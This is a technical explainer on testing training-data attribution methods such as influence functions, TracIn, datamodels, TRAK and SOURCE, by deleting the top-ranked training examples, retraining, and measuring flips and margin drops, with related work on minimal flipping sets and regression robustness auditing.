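# Testing training-data attribution by removing the top-scored examples and retraining

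## What the test asks and why retraining is needed

Training-data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a particular output of a model. Researchers use it to explain predictions, find mislabelled or poisoned data, and decide what to train on. Several attribution methods rest on mathematics that assumes simpler models than the neural networks people apply them to, so the methods need checking. In one check, the removal test, researchers delete the examples that a method ranks highest for a prediction, retrain the model, and see how the prediction changes. If one method overturns the prediction with 50 deletions and another needs 500, the first did better at finding the examples on which the prediction depended.

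### One photograph and its ranking

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark for image classifiers, has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, including automobiles, trucks and dogs. Suppose a classifier trained on it correctly labels one test photograph as an automobile. That photograph is the *query*, the example whose prediction we want to trace back to the training data. An attribution method gives each of the 50,000 training images an *attribution score* for this query. A positive score means the method estimates that the image supports the prediction, and a negative score means it estimates that the image works against it. Sorting the images by score gives a ranking, which differs from query to query.

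The classifier's raw output for the photograph is ten numbers called *logits*, one for each class, and it predicts the class with the largest logit. The *correct-class margin* is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the others. If the automobile logit is 9 and the next highest, for trucks, is 6, the margin is 3. A negative margin means the classifier gets the photograph wrong. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) chose the margin in *Datamodels* over a record of right and wrong because that record loses the model's confidence and is poorly suited to linear regression.

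A *counterfactual*, here, is the output that training would have produced from a different training set. Write $S$ for the full set, $R$ for a group of examples to delete, and $f(x;S)$ for the margin on query $x$ after training on $S$. The effect of deleting $R$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x;S)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x;S\setminus R)].$$

The expectations are averages over training runs, since initial weights and batch order alone change the result. *Retraining* means running the whole training procedure again from the beginning on the reduced set. Doing that for every group of interest takes too much compute, and most attribution methods are shortcuts that avoid it.

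### Where the scores come from

Influence functions are the oldest of these shortcuts. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to modern machine learning. The idea is to give one training example $z$ slightly more weight, work out how the best-fitting model parameters would shift, and from that how the loss on the query $q$ would shift. With the sign set so that positive means support, the score is

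$$\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Roughly, it measures how firmly the other training examples hold the parameters in place. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the query's loss if $z$ disappears. The derivation needs a strictly convex loss and a model that has reached its minimum. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition.

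TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), follows the training run instead. At each of several saved checkpoints, it takes the dot product of the loss gradients on the training example and the query, then multiplies it by the step size. It sums the results over the checkpoints. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on the example also lowers the loss on the query. The sum approximates the example's share of the total fall in the query's loss during training, which differs from the effect of deleting the example. Pruthi and colleagues consider their quantity the better one when a dataset contains near copies, since deleting one copy may do nothing even though the copies matter together. A removal test therefore evaluates TracIn on a quantity it was not derived to estimate.

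Datamodels score training examples without using gradients. The method trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's margin on the query, and fits a linear regression that predicts the margin based on which examples were in the subset. Each example's coefficient is its score. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. At 17 seconds each, this takes about two months on a single GPU, but the same models can be reused for every query.

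TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) aims to get similar scores from far fewer models. It replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights, so that each training example's gradient serves as its input features. It then reduces the size of those gradients by random projection, applies a classical formula for the effect of dropping one point from a logistic regression, averages over several models trained on random subsets, and sets small scores to zero. On the paper's own metric, TRAK came close to datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. *Unraveling The Impact of Training Samples*, an ICLR blog post, reports a replication with 90 models in which TRAK scores showed only a limited linear correlation with true margins.

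SOURCE approximates unrolling, which means differentiating the final weights back through every training step with respect to the weight on one example. Exact unrolling accounts for the optimizer and for when the example appeared, but it requires storing every intermediate state. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, instead divide the run into a few segments and treat gradients and curvature as statistically constant within each. Their main experiments used six checkpoints and three segments. With a single segment, the formula is close to an ordinary influence function, so SOURCE should improve on influence functions most where training stopped early or ran in stages.

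The last family of methods scores each training example by how close its *embedding* is to the query's. An embedding is a vector of numbers that a network computes from its input. It may come from the last hidden layer of the model under study or from an unrelated network. These methods take little compute, but they don't estimate the effect of deleting an example. As Bae and colleagues point out, they also don't distinguish harmful examples from helpful ones.

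### The test in four steps

All six families end in a ranking, so one procedure can compare them:

1. Rank the training examples by their scores for the query.
2. Delete the $k$ examples with the highest scores.
3. Retrain from scratch on the remainder, several times with different random choices.
4. Compare the query's average result with that of models trained on the full set.

The test measures whether the query flips and how much its correct-class margin drops. A *flip* means that the query was classified correctly before the removal and is misclassified, on average over the retraining runs, after it. Flips are easy to understand, but they depend on the query's starting margin. A query with a margin of 0.5 may flip after a handful of deletions, while one with a margin of 8 may survive the loss of hundreds, even if the deletions lower both margins by the same amount. The drop in margin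 also captures damage too small to cause a flip.

Step 2 takes examples one by one from the top of the list. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (the 2026 paper) points out that this ignores interactions between examples, so the top $k$ may not be the $k$ examples whose removal does the most damage.

Retraining takes the most compute, but it is needed because a method can rank plausible-looking images at the top without finding the ones that most influenced the model. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows this with image-generating models. For a CIFAR-10 automobile query, nearly every method put mostly automobiles at the top, including general-purpose image encoders that rank by visual similarity alone. Those encoders did relatively poorly once the experimenters removed the top-ranked images and retrained.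 Visual similarity could also mislead in Koh and Liang's experiments, where some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were photographs of dogs, and a handwritten 7 could make a model worse at recognising another 7.

Another check that takes little compute is to plant wrong labels in the training data and see whether a method finds them. Pruthi and colleagues evaluated TracIn this way. Finding wrong labels is useful, but Bae and colleagues consider its connection to counterfactual prediction unclear.

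### Deleting one example

The most direct use of retraining is *leave-one-out*, which means deleting a single example, training again, and comparing the change with the score. Koh and Liang tested influence functions this way in 2017. For a logistic regression on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image. They removed each in turn and retrained, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones.

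Koh and Liang also tested a small convolutional network, with 2,616 parameters, and reported a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. An ICLR Blogposts article calls the approximation in the same plot unsatisfactory. A more serious problem is that Koh and Liang continued training from the network's final weights for 30,000 steps without the deleted image, instead of retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues object to this kind of check because the result may reflect the extra steps more than the missing image, especially when the network has not converged, as here.

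Retraining from scratch removes that objection but introduces training noise, the differences between models that come only from random choices. Suppose the query's margin varies from run to run with standard deviation $\sigma$, and deleting one example shifts its average by $\delta$. With $R$ independent runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. If $\delta$ is a hundredth of $\sigma$, it takes 20,000 runs on each side to bring the standard error down to the size of the effect. If we delete a hundred such examples together and their effects add up, the shift is as large as $\sigma$, and two runs on each side are enough to do the same. This is the main reason to remove examples in groups.

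Experiments support this. Bae and colleagues found that every method's correlation with the retrained models fell sharply when the subsets were missing only one example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) did recover the effect of removing one example for a small network on a tabular dataset, but only by averaging over a very large number of seeds. In *LoRIF*'s (2026) leave-one-out check on a small language model and 1,024 training sequences, testing 50 deletions with 50 seeds took 2,550 training runs, even though the full and reduced runs shared their initial weights and batch order to reduce noise.

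The removal test in its present form owes more to Ilyas and colleagues, who wanted to know how brittle individual predictions are. They defined a query's data support as the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes retrained models misclassify the query on average. To search for that set, they removed the examples a datamodel ranked highest and retrained, repeating this for several removal sizes. They then ran the same search with other methods' rankings as baselines, which turned the measurement of brittleness into a comparison of attribution methods. Bae and colleagues call this comparison "subset removal counterfactual evaluation".

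### Deleting at random

The other common benchmark, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), also involves retraining on reduced data, but with examples removed at random. Park and colleagues draw 100 random subsets, each half the training set, and train five models on each. For a given query, the method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these 100 predictions and the models' outputs on the query, averaged over the five models for each subset. They then average the LDS over 2,000 queries.

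The LDS tests more than the top of the ranking. Suppose our automobile depends on a particular group of 100 training images. A random half of CIFAR-10 will contain about 50 of them, give or take 5, and practically never fewer than 30. So the LDS measures whether a method can tell a subset with 45 of these images from one with 55, when the scores of the other images in each subset are added into the same sum. No subset shows what happens when the whole group is removed. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also points out that a single wildly wrong score can spoil the LDS, because it enters the sum for every subset that contains the example. A method therefore needs well-calibrated scores throughout, whereas top-$k$ removal uses only the order at the head of the list.

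The two benchmarks are still related. Ilyas and colleagues fitted their datamodels only on random subsets, and the fitted coefficients predicted the effect of targeted removals of 10 to 1,280 CIFAR-10 images with a correlation of 0.96. A method that predicted the results on random subsets exactly would probably do well at removal too. Existing methods are not that accurate, and their ranking can change between the tests. When Bae and colleagues averaged each method's scores over several training runs, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10, yet on CIFAR-10 it beat the same baselines at finding images whose removal flips a prediction.

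Researchers have not settled on either the LDS or the removal test. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) rejects the LDS because it has too many problems and uses only removal, while *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reports both, with random removal as a control. Compute requirements favour the LDS because its 500 models serve every query and method, whereas a per-query removal test needs new models for each query, method and $k$. This partly explains why Bae and colleagues ran their removal test on 100 queries per task.

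## The smallest set that flips a prediction

Every removal that flips a query puts a ceiling on the size of its data support. In the notation used for counterfactuals above, the exact definition that Ilyas and colleagues give is

$$\text{support}(x) = \text{the smallest } R \subset S \text{ such that } \mathbb{E}[f(x;S\setminus R)] < 0.$$

The mean margin can be below zero even when most runs classify the query correctly. If six of ten networks give the query a margin of 1 after a removal and the other four give it −2, the mean is −0.2, so the query counts as flipped although most of the networks still label it correctly. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and keep zero as the natural threshold. The discrepancy is probably small for their networks. They trained 200 networks on one random subset of CIFAR-10 and found the margins consistent with a normal distribution, which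 has more than half its mass below zero when its mean is negative. Margins after a targeted removal may be distributed differently.

A query's support also depends on the training procedure, because the margin does. Ilyas and colleagues chose sets of CIFAR-10 training examples to remove for a ResNet-9, then removed the same sets when training a ResNet-18. Their datamodels still predicted the effects, but less accurately.

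### Upper bounds and failed flips

Finding the support with certainty would require deleting every image, then every pair, then every triple, and retraining each time. CIFAR-10 contains about 1.25 billion pairs of training images. Training one network per pair would take a single GPU more than 670 years, even at the 17 seconds per network that Ilyas and colleagues needed on half the data. The triples would take 11 million years, and the definition requires training several networks per set.

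Researchers therefore search for this set by ranking the training images. If removing the top 120 and retraining flips the query's prediction, then the support, the smallest set that flips it, contains at most 120 images. This upper bound holds however bad the ranking is, because those 120 images are one set that flips the prediction.

If deleting the top 120 images leaves the prediction correct, some other set of 120, or even of 12, might still flip it. The failure is evidence against the ranking, but it proves nothing about the size of the support. A lower bound would require ruling out every smaller set, which retraining on chosen subsets cannot do.

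The size of a set is an upper bound on the support size, the size of the smallest set that flips a prediction, only if retraining without the set confirms the flip. Ilyas and colleagues first estimated support sizes by interpolating between the removals they had tried. When they retrained without sets of the estimated sizes, only 67% of the predictions flipped. Removing 20% more images raised this to 92%. For the remaining 8%, the published size is only an unconfirmed estimate.

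This asymmetry does not affect the comparison of methods, because the method that needs fewer deletions has found the tighter bound, whatever the true minimum is. It becomes a problem when someone uses that method's count to measure how robust the prediction is.

### Sufficient sets, changed labels and low confidence

The data support is the smallest set of training images whose removal flips a prediction, although the name suggests the images that taught the network its answer. If deleting 40 images changes the prediction from automobile to truck, the other 49,960 were not enough to get the automobile right, but a network trained only on the 40 would hardly recognise anything. The number of images needed to flip a prediction can also be much larger than the number needed to teach it. Suppose the training set holds 1,000 near-identical photographs of one car, and any ten of them, together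 with the rest of the data, would teach the network to label the query. Flipping the query then takes 991 deletions, because at most nine of the photographs can remain.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried changing labels instead of deleting examples, using the same 300 test images. For each one they found the wrong class with the highest average logit, gave that label to the training images with the largest datamodel weights, and trained 20 networks for each number of changed labels. For half of the test images, changing 35 labels was enough to flip the prediction, compared with some 200 to 250 deletions. A deleted image only stops contributing, while a relabelled one also pushes the network towards the wrong class.

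In logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, a training example with features $z$ and label 1 contributes $(1-p)z$ to the gradient of the log-likelihood, where $p$ is the fitted model's probability that the label is 1. Deleting the example removes this term. Relabelling it to 0 replaces the term with $-pz$, a change of size $z$. To first order, relabelling therefore moves the parameters $1/(1-p)$ times as far as deletion, which is ten times as far at $p=0.9$.

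Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, compared relabelling with removal on such models, using influence estimates to choose the examples. By these estimates, flipping a loan-default prediction required relabelling 67 examples or removing 440, on average. The figures were 139 and 637 for movie reviews, and 49 and 412 for hate speech. They claim in the abstract that relabelling under 2% of the training points can always flip a prediction, but when they relabelled the chosen sets and retrained, predictions flipped for between 39% and 87% of test points, depending on the dataset.

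The size of a query's support depends on both how large its margin is and how that margin is spread over the training data. A small support and low confidence often go together, so they are easy to confuse, but a query with a larger margin can have a smaller support. Suppose, for simplicity, that each image contributes a fixed amount to the margin. If a query has a margin of 4 that comes from 40 images contributing 0.1 each, removing those 40 eliminates the margin. Eliminating a margin of 1 that comes from 5,000 images contributing 0.0002 each would require removing all 5,000.

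Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, also found that the flipping set tended to grow as the predicted probability moved away from 0.5, but was small for many confident predictions. When Yang, Xu and Yu corrupted up to 30% of the training labels, the number of relabellings needed to flip a prediction fell clearly, while the model's accuracy barely changed.

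### Several flipping sets for one query

A prediction can have more than one smallest flipping set. If a query has a margin of 0.95 and sixty training images each contribute 0.05 to it, removing any twenty of those images flips the prediction. There are more than four quadrillion ways to choose the twenty, and the sixty images can be divided into three flipping sets that share no images.

Two attribution methods could each return twenty of these sixty images, share none, and both be right. Low overlap between two methods' top-ranked examples therefore does not show that either is wrong. The removal test avoids this issue by comparing how many examples must be removed to flip the prediction. The prediction also survives the loss of any one of the sixty images, so an image can belong to a flipping set without being indispensable.

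More than one equally small set of training examples may flip the same prediction. This matters for one use that Yang, Jain and Wallace had in mind, letting people contest automated decisions. A student who receives a low mark from an essay-grading model might argue that the few training essays behind the mark are irrelevant to hers. Her argument is weaker if removing another set, equally small and quite reasonable, would also change the mark. They list this as a limitation, and note that the set may also depend on the random seed if the training method is randomised.

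### Searching in logistic regression

Training noise in neural networks makes it hard to measure how much larger the sets found by these searches are than the true minimum. Yang, Jain and Wallace instead used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Its loss is strictly convex and has a single best solution, so the assumptions behind influence functions hold and retraining on the same data gives the same model. One retraining is therefore enough to check whether removing a set flips the prediction.

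They built classifiers for five text datasets with two labels each. The features were either word counts (a "bag of words") or embeddings from BERT, a pretrained language model. A flip here means any change of the predicted label, including from wrong to right, which is wider than the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. The one-pass algorithm runs as follows:

1. For each training example, estimate how much the query's predicted probability would change if the example disappeared. The formula is the usual influence function, with the gradient of the probability in place of the gradient of the loss.
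2. Sort the examples so that those whose removal pushes hardest towards the other label come first.
3. Add the estimated changes to the current probability, one example at a time, until the total crosses the decision threshold. The threshold is 0.5 for every dataset except hate speech, where it is 0.25.
4. Return the examples used so far. If the list runs out before the total crosses the threshold, return nothing.

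All the scores come from the model fitted to the full data, without retraining, so the estimates become less accurate as the number of hypothetical removals grows.

The iterative algorithm is meant to correct for that drift. It starts from the set that the first pass produced and uses a single Newton step to approximate the parameters the model would have without that set. It then recomputes the influence of each example in the set at those parameters, sorts the examples again, and looks for a shorter list that still crosses the threshold. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, after 2.3 passes on average. Each new set is a subset of the one before, so the algorithm can't add an example that the first pass left out.

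The table gives the average set size, the share of test examples for which the algorithms returned a set, and the share whose prediction flipped when Yang, Jain and Wallace removed the set and retrained.

| Dataset and features | Size, one-pass | Size, iterative | Set returned | Flipped, one-pass | Flipped, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, words | 247 | 151 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
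| Movie reviews, BERT | 484 | 303 | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| Essays, words | 352 | 134 | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Essays, BERT | 484 | 135 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Emotion, words | 500 | 345 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Emotion, BERT | 524 | 327 | 83% | 78% | 71% |
| Hate speech, words | 808 | 415 | 67% | 65% | 60% |
| Hate speech, BERT | 546 | 239 | 53% | 49% | 44% |
| Tweet sentiment, words | 345 | 177 | 99% | 98% | 91% |
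| Tweet sentiment, BERT | 858 | 569 | 90% | 73% | 68% |

On movie reviews represented as word counts, nearly every set flipped its query's prediction under both algorithms, so the drop in average set size from 247 to 151 is a real gain. The one-pass sets were on average at least 1.6 times as large as necessary, even though the model suits influence functions about as well as any model can.

In other cases, part of the gain comes from sets that are too small to flip the prediction. For tweets with word counts, the average set shrank from 345 to 177, but the share of test tweets that flipped fell from 98% to 91%. The averages include the sets that failed, so they mix valid upper bounds on the size of the smallest set with numbers that are not bounds. They also vary between papers. Yang, Xu and Yu ran the same one-pass algorithm on a random subset of movie reviews and got an average of 713.

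In the essay task, which was to predict whether an essay scored in the top tenth, the algorithms returned no flipping set for about nine test essays in ten. Such sets must exist, because removing the roughly 10,500 training essays outside the top tenth would leave the model only top-scoring essays to learn from. The searches failed because the influence estimates never added up to a flip, so the empty results are not evidence that the predictions are very robust.

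In one example, the search found the smallest possible set. A movie review beginning "Manages to transcend the sex drugs and show tunes plot" was positive, but the model classified it as negative. The iterative algorithm returned a single training review, a negative one complaining of a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", and deleting it made the prediction positive. No flipping set can be smaller than one example, so the upper bound is exact here. This argument doesn't apply to a set of 151, and Yang, Jain and Wallace had no way to tell how much smaller the true minimum might be.

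### Linear regression, where some answers are exact

Economists have asked the same question about ordinary least squares, which fits a linear relation by minimising squared errors. Much applied economics relies on this method, and the main claim is often the sign of one coefficient, such as whether a policy raised or lowered incomes. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) asked how few observations one would have to drop to reverse such a conclusion. They too rejected enumeration, calculating that trying every set of four in a dataset of 400 would take over 33 years at one second per analysis. Their method scores each observation by its influence on the coefficient, sorts the scores and adds them up, much like the one-pass algorithm above, which Yang, Jain and Wallace developed independently.

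In a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households, the estimated effect of access to loans on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household, which had an influence of 4.95, changed the estimate to +0.4. Removing 15 households changed it to +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result of the opposite sign.

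It is tempting to blame outliers or a bad model, but Broderick and colleagues found the same sensitivity in simulated data with neither. By their approximation, dropping a fraction $\alpha$ of the data can reverse a conclusion when

$$\frac{\Delta}{\hat\sigma} \le \mathcal{T}_\alpha, \qquad \mathcal{T}_\alpha \le \sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change needed to reverse the conclusion, $\hat\sigma$ measures the spread of the influence scores, and $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$ depends on the shape of their tail. The sample size $N$ does not appear, whereas the standard error is roughly $\hat\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ and shrinks as $N$ grows. For $\alpha = 1\%$, the cap on $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$ is just under 0.1. With 10,000 observations, an estimate nine standard errors from zero could, in the worst case, change sign after 1% of them are removed. With a million observations, so could an estimate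 ninety standard errors from zero. Precision therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to deletion, just as a classifier's confidence doesn't guarantee that many training examples support its prediction.

Broderick and colleagues also offer what they call an exact lower bound on the largest change that dropping a given number of observations can cause. They drop the chosen observations and run the analysis again, and the largest possible change must be at least as big as the one they find. If the new run flips the result, the smallest set that flips it can be no larger than the set they dropped.

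Two published studies treated one search's failure to find a smaller set as proof that none existed. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) describes both. The first, on incarceration in the American South after Jim Crow, used a regression with 48 covariates and 504 samples. Based on a run of Broderick and colleagues' software, it reported that at least 19% of the data would have to be removed to change the conclusion. Freund and Hopkins found that removing 28 samples, under 6%, was enough. The second, on political freedom and reported economic growth, claimed a minimum of 5%, but they found a set of about 3%.

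Freund and Hopkins compute the minimum number of deletions exactly for regressions whose only covariate is whether someone received a treatment. The coefficient is then the average outcome of the treated minus the average outcome of the untreated. If it is positive, the best way to lower it by deleting a given number of people from each group is always to delete the treated people with the highest outcomes and the untreated people with the lowest. The method only has to try each way of dividing the deletions between the groups, so its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of samples. All seven microcredit trials that Broderick and colleagues studied have this form. Freund and Hopkins solved every one, and in several the true minimum was lower than the influence-based search had found.

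The problem quickly gets harder with more covariates. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, study a version that allows fractions of samples to be dropped. They showed that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, the worst-case running time must grow as $n$ to a power proportional to the number of covariates. Their algorithms gave useful bounds for up to three covariates. Freund and Hopkins instead use a general-purpose optimiser, which divides the space of solutions into regions and bounds each region. On two-covariate problems from a standard housing dataset, its upper and lower bounds agreed to within 1% in 94% of cases. On the incarceration and growth data, it found smaller flipping sets, but neither it nor any other algorithm they tried gave a useful lower bound.

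A lower bound that covers every subset at once needs a different kind of argument. Freund and Hopkins compute two constants from the full dataset. One, $C_2$, limits how much of the variation in the covariates a small group of samples can carry. The other, $C_1$, limits how hard a small group can pull on the coefficients through large residuals. If someone deletes any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the samples, the coefficient $\beta_1$ moves by at most

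$$\frac{s\sqrt{C_1\varepsilon}}{1-\sqrt{C_2\varepsilon}},$$

where $s$ is a scale factor that depends on the covariates. The sign cannot change until this exceeds $|\beta_1|$, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a fraction below which no deletion can work. On 1,000 synthetic samples with four covariates, the argument proves that at least 10% of the data must go, where the optimiser could prove nothing. On the real datasets it was no better than their other methods.

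Later work has stayed close to least squares. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) analyses randomly generated data and finds that the largest change from deleting $k$ of $n$ samples grows roughly as $(k/n)\log(n/k)$ when $k$ is small. This result describes typical data and doesn't certify a bound for a particular dataset. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) lists logistic regression as one of the important next steps for certification. These methods therefore don't cover the movie-review classifier above, and neural networks are much further from being covered because they have far more parameters and a non-convex loss.

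### A guarantee for a voting ensemble

For neural networks, one can get a lower bound on the size of the smallest set by changing how the classifier is built. Levine and Feizi developed a way to do this as a defence against tampering with training data. Their method splits the training set into disjoint parts, trains a separate network on each, and combines the networks' predictions by vote. The rule that assigns an image to a part must depend only on that image, so that deleting it doesn't move the others to different parts. The random choices made in training each network must also stay fixed.

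Suppose we split CIFAR-10's training set into 250 parts of 200 images and train one network on each. For our photograph, 170 networks vote automobile, 40 vote truck, and the other 40 vote for other classes. Deleting one training image changes the data of only one network, so at worst that network switches from automobile to truck and the lead of 130 votes shrinks by two. After any 64 deletions the lead is still at least two, so the smallest set that flips this ensemble's prediction has at least 65 images. We get this bound without searching for the set.

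The argument works because each image can affect only one vote. In an ordinary network trained on all 50,000 images, every image affects the shared parameters that produce the prediction, so one deletion could in principle move the margin by any amount. The ensemble's guarantee comes with lower accuracy, because each member sees so little data. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on all of CIFAR-10 reached 93% accuracy and one trained on a tenth of it reached 72%. A part with 200 images is 25 times smaller than that tenth. The ensemble and the ordinary network are also trained differently, so they can have different supports for the same photograph. A proof that the ensemble withstands 64 deletions therefore doesn't show whether the ordinary network would flip after five.

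## How the test is run: search grid, repeated training and readouts

For an ordinary network, the only way to confirm that removing a set of training examples flips a prediction is to retrain without them. The removal test requires choosing which values of $k$ to try, how many networks to train at each, and how to turn the resulting margins into a score for the attribution method. Published protocols differ on all three choices, which affect both the result and the amount of computation.

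### A grid of sizes and a fitted curve

Ilyas and colleagues used a fixed grid of sizes. They drew 300 CIFAR-10 test images at random, 30 from each class, and did the following for each:

1. Rank the training images by datamodel weight.
2. Delete the top 10 images and train 20 networks on the rest. Do the same for the top 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 and 1,280.
3. Average the query's margin over the 20 networks at each size.
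4. Fit a curve to the eight averages that never rises as $k$ grows, and find the $k$ at which it crosses zero.
5. Multiply this $k$ by 1.2 and return that many images from the top of the ranking.

Step 4 uses isotonic regression, which finds the non-increasing values closest to the measured averages and joins them with straight lines. A datamodel predicts a falling margin because deleting an image with a positive weight subtracts that weight from the total. Ilyas and colleagues plotted the measured margins of five queries individually, and these fell steadily.

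Suppose a query's average margin is +0.6 after 80 deletions and −0.2 after 160. The line between these points drops by 0.8 over 80 images, so it crosses zero at

$$80 + 80\times\frac{0.6}{0.8} = 140.$$

Step 5 enlarges this to 168 images. If training noise makes the margin −0.1 at 320 deletions, slightly above the −0.2 at 160, the regression replaces both values with their average, −0.15, because the fitted curve cannot rise. The crossing then moves to 144, and the returned set grows to 173 images.

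The extra 20% is needed because the expected margin at the crossing is zero, so even if the crossing were estimated exactly, a new batch of networks would give a negative average only about half the time. Adding it raised the share of confirmed flips from 67% to 92%. In the example, the expected margin at 168 deletions should be no higher than the −0.2 at 160. If the margin has a standard deviation of 1 between runs, an average over 20 runs has a standard error of 0.22, and a new average would be negative at least 81% of the time.

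Even with the same 20%, the sizes are less reliable for some methods than for others. When Ilyas and colleagues ran this search with other methods' rankings, they could confirm the estimated sets for only 60% of the queries.

A shortcut estimates support size without further training. It adds up a query's largest datamodel weights until the sum exceeds the query's average margin, then counts the weights used. Its estimates correlated strongly with those from retraining. It isn't useful for comparing attribution methods, though, because it assumes that the scores are right.

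### Fewer runs and an early stop

Bae and colleagues designed a version that needs less computation. They trained five networks on the full data and kept 100 test examples that all five classified correctly. For each test example and attribution method, they deleted the top-ranked training examples in up to six increasing amounts, training three networks for each amount. They stopped at the first amount where the three networks misclassified the test example on average. For each $k$, they reported the share of test examples that became misclassified after at most $k$ deletions.

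The table compares the compute needed to test one method on CIFAR-10. The last column is based on an assumed 34 seconds per run, twice the time Ilyas and colleagues needed to train on half the data.

| Protocol | Queries | Sizes | Runs per size | Retrainings | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, datamodels | 300 | 8 | 20 | 48,000 | 19 days |
| Ilyas and colleagues, other methods | 100 | 8 | 10 | 8,000 | 3 days |
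| Bae and colleagues | 100 | 6 | 3 | up to 1,800 | 17 hours |

The table leaves out the runs on the full data, which all methods share, and the runs that confirm the final sets. Ilyas and colleagues used 10,000 full-data runs to measure the queries' starting margins.

Stopping the search once a query flips reduces the 1,800 runs further. A query that flips at the third size takes nine runs instead of 18, so if half the queries flip there and the other half never flip, the total is 1,350. A better method therefore takes fewer runs to test. Even so, comparing eight methods by removal could take 14,400 retrainings. Bae and colleagues needed 2,000 in total for the linear datamodeling score on CIFAR-10.

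Bisection is another way to save runs. It tests a size in the middle of the range, keeps the half that should contain the crossing, and repeats. *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images* (Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023) used it on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 1,280 deletions. On the grid's eight sizes, bisection needs at most four tests per query instead of eight. Finding the exact number between 1 and 1,280 takes up to 11 tests, more than the full grid, but for some queries the grid can only narrow the number to between 640 and 1,280.

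Bisection works only if the margin keeps falling as more images are removed. Singla and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that several attribution methods are additive, meaning that a group's predicted effect is the sum of its members' scores. This additivity applies to the predictions, so the real margin could still rise.

A wrong answer during bisection also permanently excludes the correct half of the range. This does little harm if the margin crosses zero steeply, because wrong answers are then likely only near the crossing. If the margin stays near zero over several hundred deletions, one unlucky batch of runs can shift the estimate by hundreds.

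### Flips that come from training noise

Training noise can completely hide the effect of the data. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured this for leave-one-out on small two-class image classifiers trained on about 1,000 images. They deleted one image, retrained from the same initial weights, recorded the change in loss on a test image, and did this for every training image. They then repeated the whole procedure from other initial weights.

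The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.04 on handwritten digits and 0.01 on handwritten letters. The top tenths of the two lists overlapped by 19% on digits and 12% on letters, compared with 10% expected by chance. Changing the order of the training data gave similarly low correlations.

K and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out is a poor standard for judging attribution methods. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* disputes this, arguing that noise can produce a low correlation even when a method predicts the tiny effect of one deletion well. Noise still matters when removing groups of examples if the query's margin is close to zero, because the test counts the query as flipped when its margin crosses zero.

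Suppose again that the margin has a standard deviation of 1 between runs, and that a query still has an expected margin of 0.95 after some deletion. An average over three runs has a standard error of 0.58, so about 5% of the time it falls below zero and the query appears to flip. With 20 runs, that would happen about once in 100,000 tries.

Stopping at the first flip gives chance several tries. If the false-flip rate is 5% at each of six sizes and the results are independent, the probability of at least one false flip is

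$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%.$$

The false-flip rate would be lower if reusing the same random seeds made the errors at different sizes similar. The errors are also asymmetric. If noise hides a real flip at one size, the search continues and will probably find it at the next, but a false flip ends the search without a recheck.

False flips help weak methods more than strong ones, because weak methods leave more queries for noise to flip. If one method truly flips 60 of 100 queries by the largest size, another flips 20, and noise flips 26% of the rest, the measured shares are about 71% and 41%. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 29.

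A second test guards against false flips. If the search stops only when three networks trained with new seeds repeat the flip, the false-flip rate at each size drops from 5% to 0.25%, and the total over six sizes drops from 26% to 1.5%. This adds only about three training runs for each query that flips. It also makes the search miss some real flips whose margin is just below zero, so the search tends to report larger sets than necessary.

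The choice of queries introduces another bias. A query that networks classify correctly 99% of the time has a 95% chance of passing the five-network filter, while one they classify correctly 80% of the time has a 33% chance. The filter therefore removes many borderline queries, which probably need few deletions to flip, and this lowers the share flipped at small $k$.

Some borderline queries still pass by chance. If networks get a query right 80% of the time, at least two of three new networks will get it wrong about 10% of the time, even when no training examples are removed.

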